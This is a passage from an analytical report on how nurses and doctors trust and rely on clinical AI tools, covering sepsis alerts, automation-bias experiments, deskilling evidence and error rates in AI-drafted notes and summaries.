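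A memorable error can quickly undo trust. Some of the Norwegian staff wrote that a badly performing AI system had lowered their trust in such systems generally, including ones they had not used. Dunker and colleagues cite earlier research on "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to lose confidence in software after a single mistake they would excuse in a colleague. But *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of automated driving, found that trust dropped after a malfunction and recovered as the system kept working without errors. Sepsis alerts are a harder case, because even good ones are often wrong.

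A simple calculation shows how much one alert should change a nurse's mind. Suppose she thinks a new tool is equally likely to be a good one, with 30% of its alerts right, or a poor one, with 12% right. If the first alert is false, the chance that the tool is good becomes:

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.88) = 44%

If the first alert is right, the chance becomes:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.12) = 71%

A false alert should barely lower the nurse's opinion of the tool, because both tools produce many false alerts. A correct alert should raise it much more. But the nurse sees the false alarms and may never hear that an alert was correct if doctors diagnose the patient after a transfer to intensive care. Hospitals could correct this by telling ward staff what happened to the patients they were alerted about. The calculation covers only how often the tool is right. If an alert led to harmful treatment, a nurse would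 have good reason to be wary of the protocol after one case.

People who have to answer alerts seem to care at least as much about whether a tool fits their work as about its accuracy. In the Emory survey, 91% rated it important that a tool not disrupt their workflow, and 88% rated better patient outcomes as important. One nurse told the interviewers, "make me click more, people will avoid it". Henry and colleagues' interviewees liked that TREWS helped them decide which patient to see next and kept nurses and doctors informed about the same case, which made it useful even when the diagnosis was already clear.

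*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* is an interview study of another sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch. The tool's designers replaced a continuous risk score with three coloured categories to make it quicker to read. Rapid-response nurses monitored the display and passed their assessments to emergency physicians. The nurses liked the design and could add the tool to their existing routine. They had also advised the hospital frequently during its development, so the study cannot show how much of their approval came from the tool's convenience and how much from being consulted.

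### Colleagues, consultation and vendors

Doctors say evidence matters more to them than colleagues' opinions. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of physicians said it was important that a trusted organisation had validated a tool's safety and effectiveness. About 48% said a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty was important, and about 44% said it was important to know other physicians who used the tool.

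Those answers may understate the influence of colleagues, because saying you follow evidence is more respectable than saying you follow your department head. Few doctors have time to read a validation study for every tool, so it is reasonable to rely on a colleague who has read the study or used the tool for months. Henry and colleagues' interviewees readily said they had started using TREWS because someone they respected endorsed it. At Emory, clinicians wanted to learn new software from a "super user", a co-worker with extra training, and most rejected online courses.

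The AMA's question does not measure whether physicians think less of a colleague who uses AI. A doctor could be glad that others have tried a tool and still suspect that a colleague who consults it on every case is not a very good doctor. Ordinary surveys detect this suspicion poorly because respondents may not want to admit it. Researchers need to have clinicians rate the same doctor handling the same case, with and without AI, and compare the ratings.

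Most clinicians want a say in which tools they use. In the AMA survey, 55% of physicians wanted to be consulted about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted responsibility for it. Consultation may increase trust because people feel heard, but it can also improve the tool. After hearing from clinicians, TREWS's developers changed when its alerts appeared, so the hospital's staff had helped shape the tool and had better reason to trust it. A hospital that consulted staff but changed nothing would probably gain much less.

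A doctor who distrusts a company with patient data might still believe its model predicts sepsis well. Only 8% of the Norwegian staff trusted commercial suppliers to store health data and use it to train AI securely, lawfully and ethically, compared with 78% for public health care providers. Norwegians tend to trust their public institutions, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere. In the AMA survey, 71% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patients' privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools it provided or sponsored. Both findings concern privacy and data handling, but they suggest that a hospital's decision to sponsor a tool can reassure clinicians, which is a reason for it to test the tool properly first.

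### The BioButton and the bedsore tool

In 2023, UC Davis Health introduced a chest sensor called the BioButton and described it as "transformational". Melissa Beebe and other nurses questioned the device. Beebe had used a clause in the nurses' union contract to request a formal discussion before the rollout. She told Scientific American that managers treated nurses who raised questions as resistant to technology.

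Beebe often responded to the sensor's alarms and found nothing wrong. She already had her own sense of which patients needed watching, and she found the device's added warnings excessive and uninformative. The hospital used the device for about a year. Beebe said the hospital found that nurses noticed trouble much sooner than the device did in the very sick patients it was meant to help. UC Davis said the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring.

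The two accounts are compatible, and neither includes figures. If both are right, the nurses' doubts about the device were fair. More training or a more enthusiastic colleague might have persuaded them to trust it more, but would not have made it detect anything sooner. UC Davis ran the sensor alongside its usual monitors, so it could check whether the sensor detected anything sooner than they did.

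At Mount Sinai in New York, any employee can propose a digital tool. The wound-care nurse who suggested the hospital's bedsore model now trains other nurses to use it. Robbie Freeman, the chief digital transformation officer and a former bedside nurse, told Scientific American that the tool has a high adoption rate, partly because of the nurse's enthusiasm. The article does not give the rate or include the views of the nurses she trained. Freeman is responsible for such projects, so his account is not neutral.

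The bedsore tool and the BioButton differ in too many other ways to show that nurses accept tools because nurses propose them and reject tools because managers buy them. Bedsores develop slowly enough that a nurse can usually finish another task before responding. Turning the patient rarely does harm and does not require a doctor's order. Nurses have also long scored patients for bedsore risk by hand. The BioButton's alerts were about vital signs, which could change for many reasons, and often left the nurse with nothing to do after checking. A wound-care nurse might be more likely than a vendor to choose a problem that nurses can act on, so her involvement could matter even if her colleagues never learned that the idea was hers.

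High adoption also does not mean that the model prevents bedsores. To find out, Mount Sinai would need to compare how many patients develop them with and without the model.

### Nurses and doctors

Nurses are less likely than doctors to use AI at work but more hopeful about it. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 692 nurses and 2,065 physicians in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026, according to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*. The first five rows below come from Elsevier's announcement, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), and the last two from Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds*.

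| | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work | 41% | 57% |
| Expect AI to improve the quality of care in 5 to 10 years | 61% | 55% |
| Expect AI to improve patient outcomes in 2 to 3 years | 59% | 53% |
| Believe AI enhances their autonomy | 46% | 37% |
| Expect AI to save them time in 2 to 3 years | 55% | 70% |
| Rate their institution's governance of AI positively | 51% | 27% |
| Rate their institution's AI training positively | 46% | 18% |

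Only 42% of nurses called today's AI tools trustworthy, according to the nurses' edition of Elsevier's *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026). The main report's summary describes nurses as more positive than doctors about trustworthiness but does not give the doctors' figure. The summary also reports that 41% of nurses feel their views are never or rarely adequately represented in organisational decisions, whereas Elsevier's announcement applies that figure specifically to decisions about AI.

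Nurses' optimism may partly reflect the tools they have in mind. Nurses who use AI commonly use general chatbots for their own education and for teaching patients, and someone who likes a chatbot for writing a leaflet may still distrust a deterioration alert. The nurses may also have come from different countries than the doctors, so some of the differences between the two groups could reflect their health systems. Elsevier sells clinical reference and decision tools, so it has an interest in finding an unmet need for them.

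American physicians have become more positive about AI. In the AMA survey, 76% saw at least some advantage in it for patient care, up from 65% in 2023, while 40% were equally excited and concerned. The AMA announced that 81% of physicians use AI, but that figure includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, so most of the physicians who reported using AI were not describing the kind of output that Adam Hart or Melissa Beebe had to act on.

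### When attitudes do not predict use

Clinicians' use of AI depends on whether their hospital has bought the tools, as well as on their attitudes. Nurses in Elsevier's survey viewed AI more favorably than doctors did but didn't use it more, and one likely reason is that they have fewer suitable tools. Similarly, 57% to 58% of American physicians were enthusiastic about certain documentation tools, but only 28% had them in their practice.

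Staff sometimes have to answer alerts they distrust, as Elven Mitchell's colleagues do at Kaiser Permanente. Even clinicians with more choice may respond to most alerts while disagreeing with many of them. The clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed generally responded to TREWS alerts, but said they followed their own judgment when they disagreed with the software.

Clinicians' reported trust also depends on the question they are asked. Of the 22 Emory clinicians who had used AI in practice, 17 were at least moderately confident in its recommendations, yet 12 named lack of trust in those recommendations as a barrier to adoption, so at least seven gave both answers. They may have been thinking of their own experience when they answered the first question, and of their colleagues or other tools when they answered the second.

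A hospital would learn more by asking staff about one named tool and comparing their answers with the tool's alert log. The log alone could also mislead. At UC Davis, it might have shown Beebe responding to repeated BioButton alarms while she was concluding that the device gave her little new information.

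## Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

An alert log records what clinicians did after an alert, but not what they would have done without it or whether they were right. Researchers can find out by giving clinicians cases with known answers and recording their answers before and after they see the AI's advice. Wrong advice makes even experienced doctors less accurate, but it is hard to say by how much because several well-known figures measure something other than overreliance.

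### Measuring reliance case by case

Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong advice and acting on the difference. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring it with two shares, whose formulas also appear in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024):

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

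relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

A low first share indicates underreliance, and a low second share indicates overreliance. Suppose a clinician and an AI tool each judge the same 100 cases, with these invented results:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 62 | 13 | 75 |
| Clinician wrong | 18 | 7 | 25 |
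| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Working alone, the clinician scores 75 out of 100 and the AI scores 80. After seeing the AI's answers, she accepts 12 of the 18 good corrections (67%) and resists 8 of the 13 pieces of bad advice (62%). If she also keeps the 62 answers that both got right, and stays wrong on the 7 that both got wrong, her final score is 62 + 12 + 8 = 82, which is better than either alone. If she resists only 3 of the 13, she scores 77, which is 2 points better than she did alone but 3 points worse than the AI alone.

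If a is the first share and r the second, her score is:

62 + 18a + 13r

With a at two thirds, she has to resist at least 7 of the 13 to beat the AI.

A hospital would learn little about the clinician's judgment from her rate of accepting the AI's advice alone. In the first version, there were 31 cases where either she or the AI was right, but not both. She changed her answer in 17 of them, an acceptance rate of 55%. Other clinicians could have the same rate but very different scores.

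| Good corrections accepted, of 18 | Bad advice accepted, of 13 | Acceptance rate | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 55% | 92 |
| 12 | 5 | 55% | 82 |
| 4 | 13 | 55% | 66 |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people's reliance on AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure reflects who was right. Ten studies used an older approach that counts any correct final answer as appropriate reliance. In the example, this approach would count the 62 cases where the clinician already had the right answer as appropriate reliance on the AI.

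The two shares are also limited because they treat all mistakes as equal, although missing sepsis is usually worse than drawing blood unnecessarily. Measuring them also requires clinicians to give an answer before seeing the advice, which may make them think harder than usual. On a ward, the alert often arrives before the nurse has formed an opinion, so there is no first answer to record.

### The mammography and X-ray experiments

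Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Psychologists call the first a commission error and the second an omission error. A nurse who relaxes because no sepsis alert has appeared is at risk of an omission error. Most of the experiments here test commission errors.

Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether doctors treat advice differently when they think it comes from a machine. They showed chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 265 physicians, about half of them radiologists and the rest from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Radiologists rated the quality of the advice lower when it had the AI label, while the other physicians did not. Both groups made worse diagnoses when the advice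 was wrong, whichever label it had. The radiologists' scepticism about AI therefore did little to protect them from wrong advice, and some of what researchers call automation bias may be a tendency to follow advice from any source.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

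| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are larger than the harm from wrong advice, because right advice also raises the figures in the first column. The radiologists did not read the same mammograms without help, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right on their own. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave them a reason to trust the system. Even so, a fall from 80% to 20% is hard to explain without much overreliance.

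### Wrong advice from a language model

In 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial of wrong advice from a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult a version in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to use the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

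Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning, which averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only half the cases in the flawed set contained errors, so if the other cases were unaffected, scores fell by an average of about 28 points on the cases with errors. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

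The researchers attribute the 28-point difference to automation bias, but it combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial could not separate the two because it had no group working without AI. Suppose a physician would score 70% alone and 85% with good advice. If she receives wrong advice and ignores it completely, she still scores 15 points less than a colleague who received good advice.

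A later trial by the same group used the same six-case design and again inserted errors in three cases. Both trials show how physicians respond to planted errors in cases where the chatbot would otherwise have been right. A chatbot's own mistakes are probably more common in cases that doctors also find hard, and may be harder to spot.

### Pathologists who met the AI halfway

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model with natural errors. It was accurate on about half the images and far off on many of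 the others.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted judgments, the expert moved their estimate across 25% to agree with the AI. The AI was right in 29 of these and wrong in 38.

Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier studies of other specialties. This may make overreliance look rarer than it was, because the 560 judgments include every case in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The clinician in the invented example would have a rate of only 10% by this method, although she followed 10 of the 13 pieces of bad advice (77%) that could have changed a right answer. The paper does not report how often an expert who was correct received wrong advice from the AI, so its 7% can't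 be converted into relative self-reliance.

Some of the 67 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about these estimates, and one who put an image at 23% in the first round might well put it at 27% two weeks later. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often that happens.

The experts' estimates nonetheless moved towards the AI's. On average, the final estimate was close to 0.55 times the expert's first estimate plus 0.44 times the AI's. If an expert's first estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, the final estimate would be near 30%. The expert may see this as a sensible compromise, but she has crossed the 25% line. Psychologists call this pull towards a number one has just seen "anchoring". It was weaker when the AI's estimate was poor, but did not disappear.

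Compromise is often a good policy when two imperfect judges disagree. The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points when working alone to about 12 with the AI. But when they agreed with the AI by moving their estimates across the threshold where treatment or testing changes, they were wrong more often than right. A tool can make estimates more accurate on average and still lead to wrong decisions near that threshold.

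### AI that shows its searches

Some newer language models can look up guidelines, use calculators and examine parts of an image before they answer, and show the user what they did. Developers call such systems agentic. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, tested whether physicians rely on them more. Three physicians compared answers to 315 cases with images, drawn mostly from examinations and textbooks. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 with the tools switched off, and the older GPT-4o.

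The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases. They most often said this was because it cited literature and guidelines. When they rejected its reasoning, their most common complaint was that it was circular.

The physicians also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. They put the agentic version's answer first in 23.9% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 27.4% for o3 without tools. Yan and colleagues call these rates of overreliance, but the physicians had to put one answer first even if they disliked all three. The agentic version was right in only 34.9% of cases, so in many cases the top-ranked answer must have been just the least bad. The gap between 23.9% and 27.4% is also small enough to be due to chance.

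The ranking creates a similar problem for underreliance. The physicians did not rank o3 without tools first in 52.9% of the cases where it was right, compared with 4.6% for the version with tools. But when both were right, only one could come first, and the physicians usually preferred the one that showed its sources. The study gives good evidence about which kind of reasoning three physicians found more convincing, but to measure reliance, the researchers would have needed to record the physicians' own answers before and after they saw each version's advice. The AI's answers date from June 2025, and newer models would probably be right more often.

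### What experience protects against

Experienced clinicians generally resist wrong advice better. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale with each step up through four bands of experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions with 20 residents, found that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower at the higher of two levels of training. The effect is very large, but the sample was very small, and the paper calls for larger studies to check the result.

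This is probably because experienced clinicians have firmer opinions of their own to compare with the tool's output. Their experience should help most on familiar problems. An experienced dialysis nurse may see at once why a fluid recommendation is dangerous, but that experience may not help when a chatbot suggests a rare metabolic disease.

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experience also does not reliably predict who benefits from AI overall. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu et al., 2024) examined how AI affected 140 radiologists across 15 chest X-ray tasks. Some improved and others got worse, and neither years in practice, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI before reliably predicted which. The less accurate radiologists did not consistently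 gain more than the others.

These findings are compatible, because a clinician who resists bad advice may also resist good advice. Suppose a more stubborn clinician in the invented example resists 11 of the 13 pieces of bad advice but accepts only 8 of the 18 good corrections. She scores 81, one point less than the colleague who resisted only 8 of the 13. A hospital that let only its senior staff use a tool, because they were harder to mislead, might gain little from it.

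Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide to when they should take more care with AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less. But higher confidence while using the AI was associated with more reliance on it, perhaps because agreeing with the AI made people feel surer. Asking clinicians to take more care when they feel uncertain would not help much if bad advice removes their uncertainty.

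### Loss of skill

The measures so far don't account for changes in the clinician's own ability. If using AI erodes that ability, she will solve fewer of the cases the AI gets wrong, and so be less able to resist bad advice. In the invented example, a clinician who used each piece of advice perfectly could score 93. If she could no longer solve 6 of the 13 cases that only she got right, her maximum score would fall to 87.

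The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken doctors' own skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

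A fall of six points is large enough to matter because adenomas that doctors miss can become cancers. The researchers suggest that doctors who had grown used to the highlighting searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and critics pointed out that other things changed at the same time. The centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with the software, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

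After the software was introduced, even colonoscopies that used it found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, fewer than doctors had found without it a few months earlier. Loss of skill could explain this if it was severe enough to outweigh the software's help, but so could a heavier workload or healthier patients, either of which would lower detection with and without AI. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill, though it is long enough to pick up a lazy habit, which might be easier to reverse.

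A better test would randomly assign centres to receive the software immediately or a year later, and measure detection without it at intervals in both groups. Until someone runs such a trial, the Polish result is a reason for hospitals to keep checking how well staff work unaided, but not strong evidence that AI makes doctors worse. It also may not apply to sepsis alerts, because the colonoscopy software marks where to look while the doctor is looking, whereas a nurse with a sepsis alert usually still has to measure the pulse and temperature. Nurses who have only worked with alerts are a greater worry, because they may never have learned to recognise a deteriorating patient without them.

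### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people anchor on the AI's answer, having them write down their own first may help. Raees and Papangelis list this kind of intervention, called cognitive forcing, among the few that improved reliance in the experiments they reviewed. But most of those experiments tested members of the public, and doctors may behave differently.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians did better when they saw an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. The trial involved 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. For each written case, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis first and 43 gave their own first. In both groups, the software then set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average and those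 who answered first scored 82%, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The AI alone averaged 87%, so following it more closely would usually have raised a physician's score. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well deciding before or after seeing the AI's analysis protects against bad advice, even though its results appear to count against deciding first. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the analysis and rose in 36%.

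Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could anchor on the doctor's answers. Physicians in the group that answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time in that group, compared with 3% in the group where the AI went first. A list that repeats the doctor's diagnoses adds little, and the doctor could easily mistake it for confirmation. Developers could prevent this by having the software complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers.

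Deciding first also takes time, though it added only about a minute per case in this trial. Deciding first makes more sense for a diagnosis a doctor is already working on than for a sepsis alert, which is meant to draw attention to a patient nobody was worried about.

### Showing uncertainty

A tool can also show how uncertain its advice is, which should in principle help clinicians follow strong advice and question weak advice. Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance. They also list some common types of explanation, which, as described earlier, had mixed results with clinicians.

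More forceful warnings did better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint on the second trial by the group in Pakistan, tested them on 72 AI-trained physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. Half saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other half first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a traffic light and a numerical rating of the recommendation, averaged from the judgments of three other language models. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

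The result is promising, but the warnings came from other AI models, so physicians may have shifted their reliance from one model to several. This works when those models are right. They probably caught the planted errors easily, since the researchers had inserted them into otherwise correct answers. Because language models learn from similar text, all four could make the same mistake on a hard case. The physician would then see a green light beside wrong advice, which might be worse than no light. A fairer test would use the chatbot's natural errors and report how often the light was green when the advice was wrong.

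The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the traffic light, so it cannot show which of them helped. A general accuracy figure is much easier to provide than the traffic light, and a hospital could already display one beside a sepsis alert.

### Training and time to verify

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to buy, but it isn't enough. All 44 physicians in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. Neither this trial nor the warning trial compared trained with untrained physicians, so neither shows whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Practicing on a tool's real mistakes, and seeing the correct answer afterwards, might help clinicians more than general instruction about AI's weaknesses, because they would learn what that tool gets wrong.

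The pathologists judged half the images with a ten-second countdown, and gave in to wrong advice 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. When they gave in, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. They also gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure. More time seems to have made the mistakes smaller but not less frequent, though 38 cases are too few to be sure.

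Extra time helps clinicians catch wrong advice only if they have something to check. A pathologist who looks longer at the same image can count more cells, but this is slow. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert can retake the patient's temperature or ask when they last passed urine, and may learn something that was not in the model's data. A hospital that wants staff to catch bad advice should give them a few minutes and a specific check to make, and have someone cover their other patients while they do it.

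### From written cases to a busy ward

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people at computers who knew they were in a study. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised research on language models in diagnosis has used fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor in a real consultation is still gathering information when the advice arrives. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers. The clinician studies described here tested almost only doctors, so they provide little evidence about nurses.

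The experiments probably exaggerate some of the harm. Researchers plant many errors because they need enough of them to study. If wrong advice lowers scores by 28 points on the cases it affects, it lowers the average by 14 points when half the advice is wrong, but by only 1.4 points when it is wrong in one case in twenty. Right advice in the other nineteen cases could easily make up for that. Clinicians can also examine a real patient, as Adam Hart did when he noticed the dialysis catheter, whereas participants reading a written case have only the facts the researchers included.

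Other features of the ward make overreliance more likely. When errors are rare, people tend to stop looking for them, whereas experiment participants who expect a trick may be unusually alert. Nurses are also often interrupted halfway through checking. The advice in these experiments came only from a screen, and participants could ignore it without consequences. By contrast, Hart's charge nurse repeated the software's conclusion as an instruction, and Melissa Beebe believed that she could face discipline for departing from the protocol. A nurse in that position may follow advice despite knowing it is wrong, and practice at spotting errors would not prevent that.

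Sepsis alerts are also wrong more often than the AI in these experiments. Most alerts from Epic's model are false, so a nurse who has answered dozens of them is at least as likely to ignore a true alert as to be misled by a false one. Experiments in which the AI is right at least half the time cannot show how she will respond.

Hospitals could measure this themselves. For a few weeks, nurses opening an alert could first record with one click whether they already suspected sepsis, and reviewers could later establish which patients had it. The hospital would then know how often the alert changed a nurse's mind and how often that change was correct. The extra click would annoy nurses, and the reviewers would have to judge each case without knowing what the alert had shown. They would also need to include some patients who never set off an alert, or the hospital would learn nothing about cases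 that both the nurse and the software missed.

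## Checking notes, summaries and messages written by AI

An AI-drafted note can be harder to check than a sepsis alert, which is a single claim that a nurse can check against the patient in front of her. The note may have thirty sentences, and the doctor has to check them against her memory of the conversation. The draft reads smoothly whether or not it is right, and once she signs it, it becomes her own record of the visit. She will notice an omission only if she remembers what the patient told her, because nothing on the page will look wrong.

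### From the conversation to the signature

An ambient scribe records the visit. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model picks out what seems medically relevant and rewrites it as a note, with headings such as history, examination and plan. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a test of six products for Canadian primary care, found that nearly all drafted a note in about a minute after a 15-minute visit. The clinician then reads the draft, edits it and signs it.

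Errors can enter at every step. The audio recording does not capture a nod, or a rash that the doctor sees but does not mention. The software may attribute a husband's symptoms to his wife, and the language model may drop a symptom or invent one. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science professor at Columbia University quoted in The Hospitalist, warns that these systems tend to fill gaps with plausible language, which can hide omissions.

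Human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of the research on voice technology. But speech recognition alone often produces a wrong word that looks out of place, whereas a language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* also cautions against applying the older evidence to every modern AI scribe, because a scribe interprets the conversation as well as transcribing it.

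### How often drafts are wrong

UC Davis Health tested an AI scribe for two months in 2024, and 31 physicians used it for 7,545 clinic notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports their ratings of 356 of the drafts. The physicians found omissions in 18% of these drafts and hallucinations (details the software made up) in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes. Another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and a third left out a discussion of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication.

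If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had a potentially serious error. The physicians worked from memory, usually a few hours after the visit, so the 18% includes only the omissions they noticed. But they counted as an omission anything they would have included themselves, and they rated nearly half of the omissions as the mildest kind.

In the preprint *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared notes with transcripts rather than relying on memory. They ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, the panel failed to refute at least one error. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. During one call, the clinician said aloud that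 an examination was not possible, but the note described the patient's rash in an examination section, where a doctor skimming it would expect to find examination results.

The 31.3% rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes they rechecked contained an error, depending on the standard. In a blind check, a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors but judged all nine rejected ones in the sample to be real, so the strict count probably misses some. The scribes invented some names and dates because they had no access to patient records. A hospital's system might prevent these errors, and without them the rate was 24.8%.

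Error rates per sentence can make the same software look much safer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47%. If a note has 30 sentences and errors occur independently, the chance that it contains at least one hallucination is:

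1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ = 36%

Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower this figure. Even so, a vendor could truthfully advertise that more than 98% of its tool's sentences are free of hallucinations while a doctor using it found invented details in several notes a day.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports a comparison of notes written by eleven AI scribes and eighteen people for five standard cases. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. Doctors make mistakes in their notes too, but the AI notes were consistently worse, particularly in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

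### Chart summaries and handoffs

To summarise a chart, software collects earlier notes, test results and medication lists, and a language model condenses them. The clinician reads the summary before seeing the patient, often because she has no time to read the whole chart. She can check a doubtful sentence by opening the original document, but she may not notice an omission because she has no memory of a conversation to compare with the summary.

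Omissions were the main weakness of the AI summaries that a breast surgery team tried for 62 patients. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, the team gave 84% of the summaries high scores for accuracy but marked 45% down for leaving out relevant information. Most of the summaries had links to the source documents, which help a reader verify what the summary includes but don't lead the reader to a document that the software ignored.

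A single wrong word can also reverse a finding. Reviewers for *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found two summaries with inaccurate examination findings. One listed a bedside test used in patients with dizziness as positive when it was negative. The model also invented follow-up appointments.

Summaries written by people also contain errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in those by clinicians. But they rated the AI's version higher overall in only 25 of 70 cases.

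These studies are only indirect evidence about nursing handoffs, in which nurses ending a shift brief those starting the next one about their patients. The outgoing nurse can compare an AI-drafted handoff with what she saw during her twelve-hour shift. The incoming nurse has only the text, so she could easily miss an omission, such as a patient's new confusion. The outgoing nurse therefore needs to check the draft, but she has to do it at the end of her shift, when she is most tired and most wants to go home.

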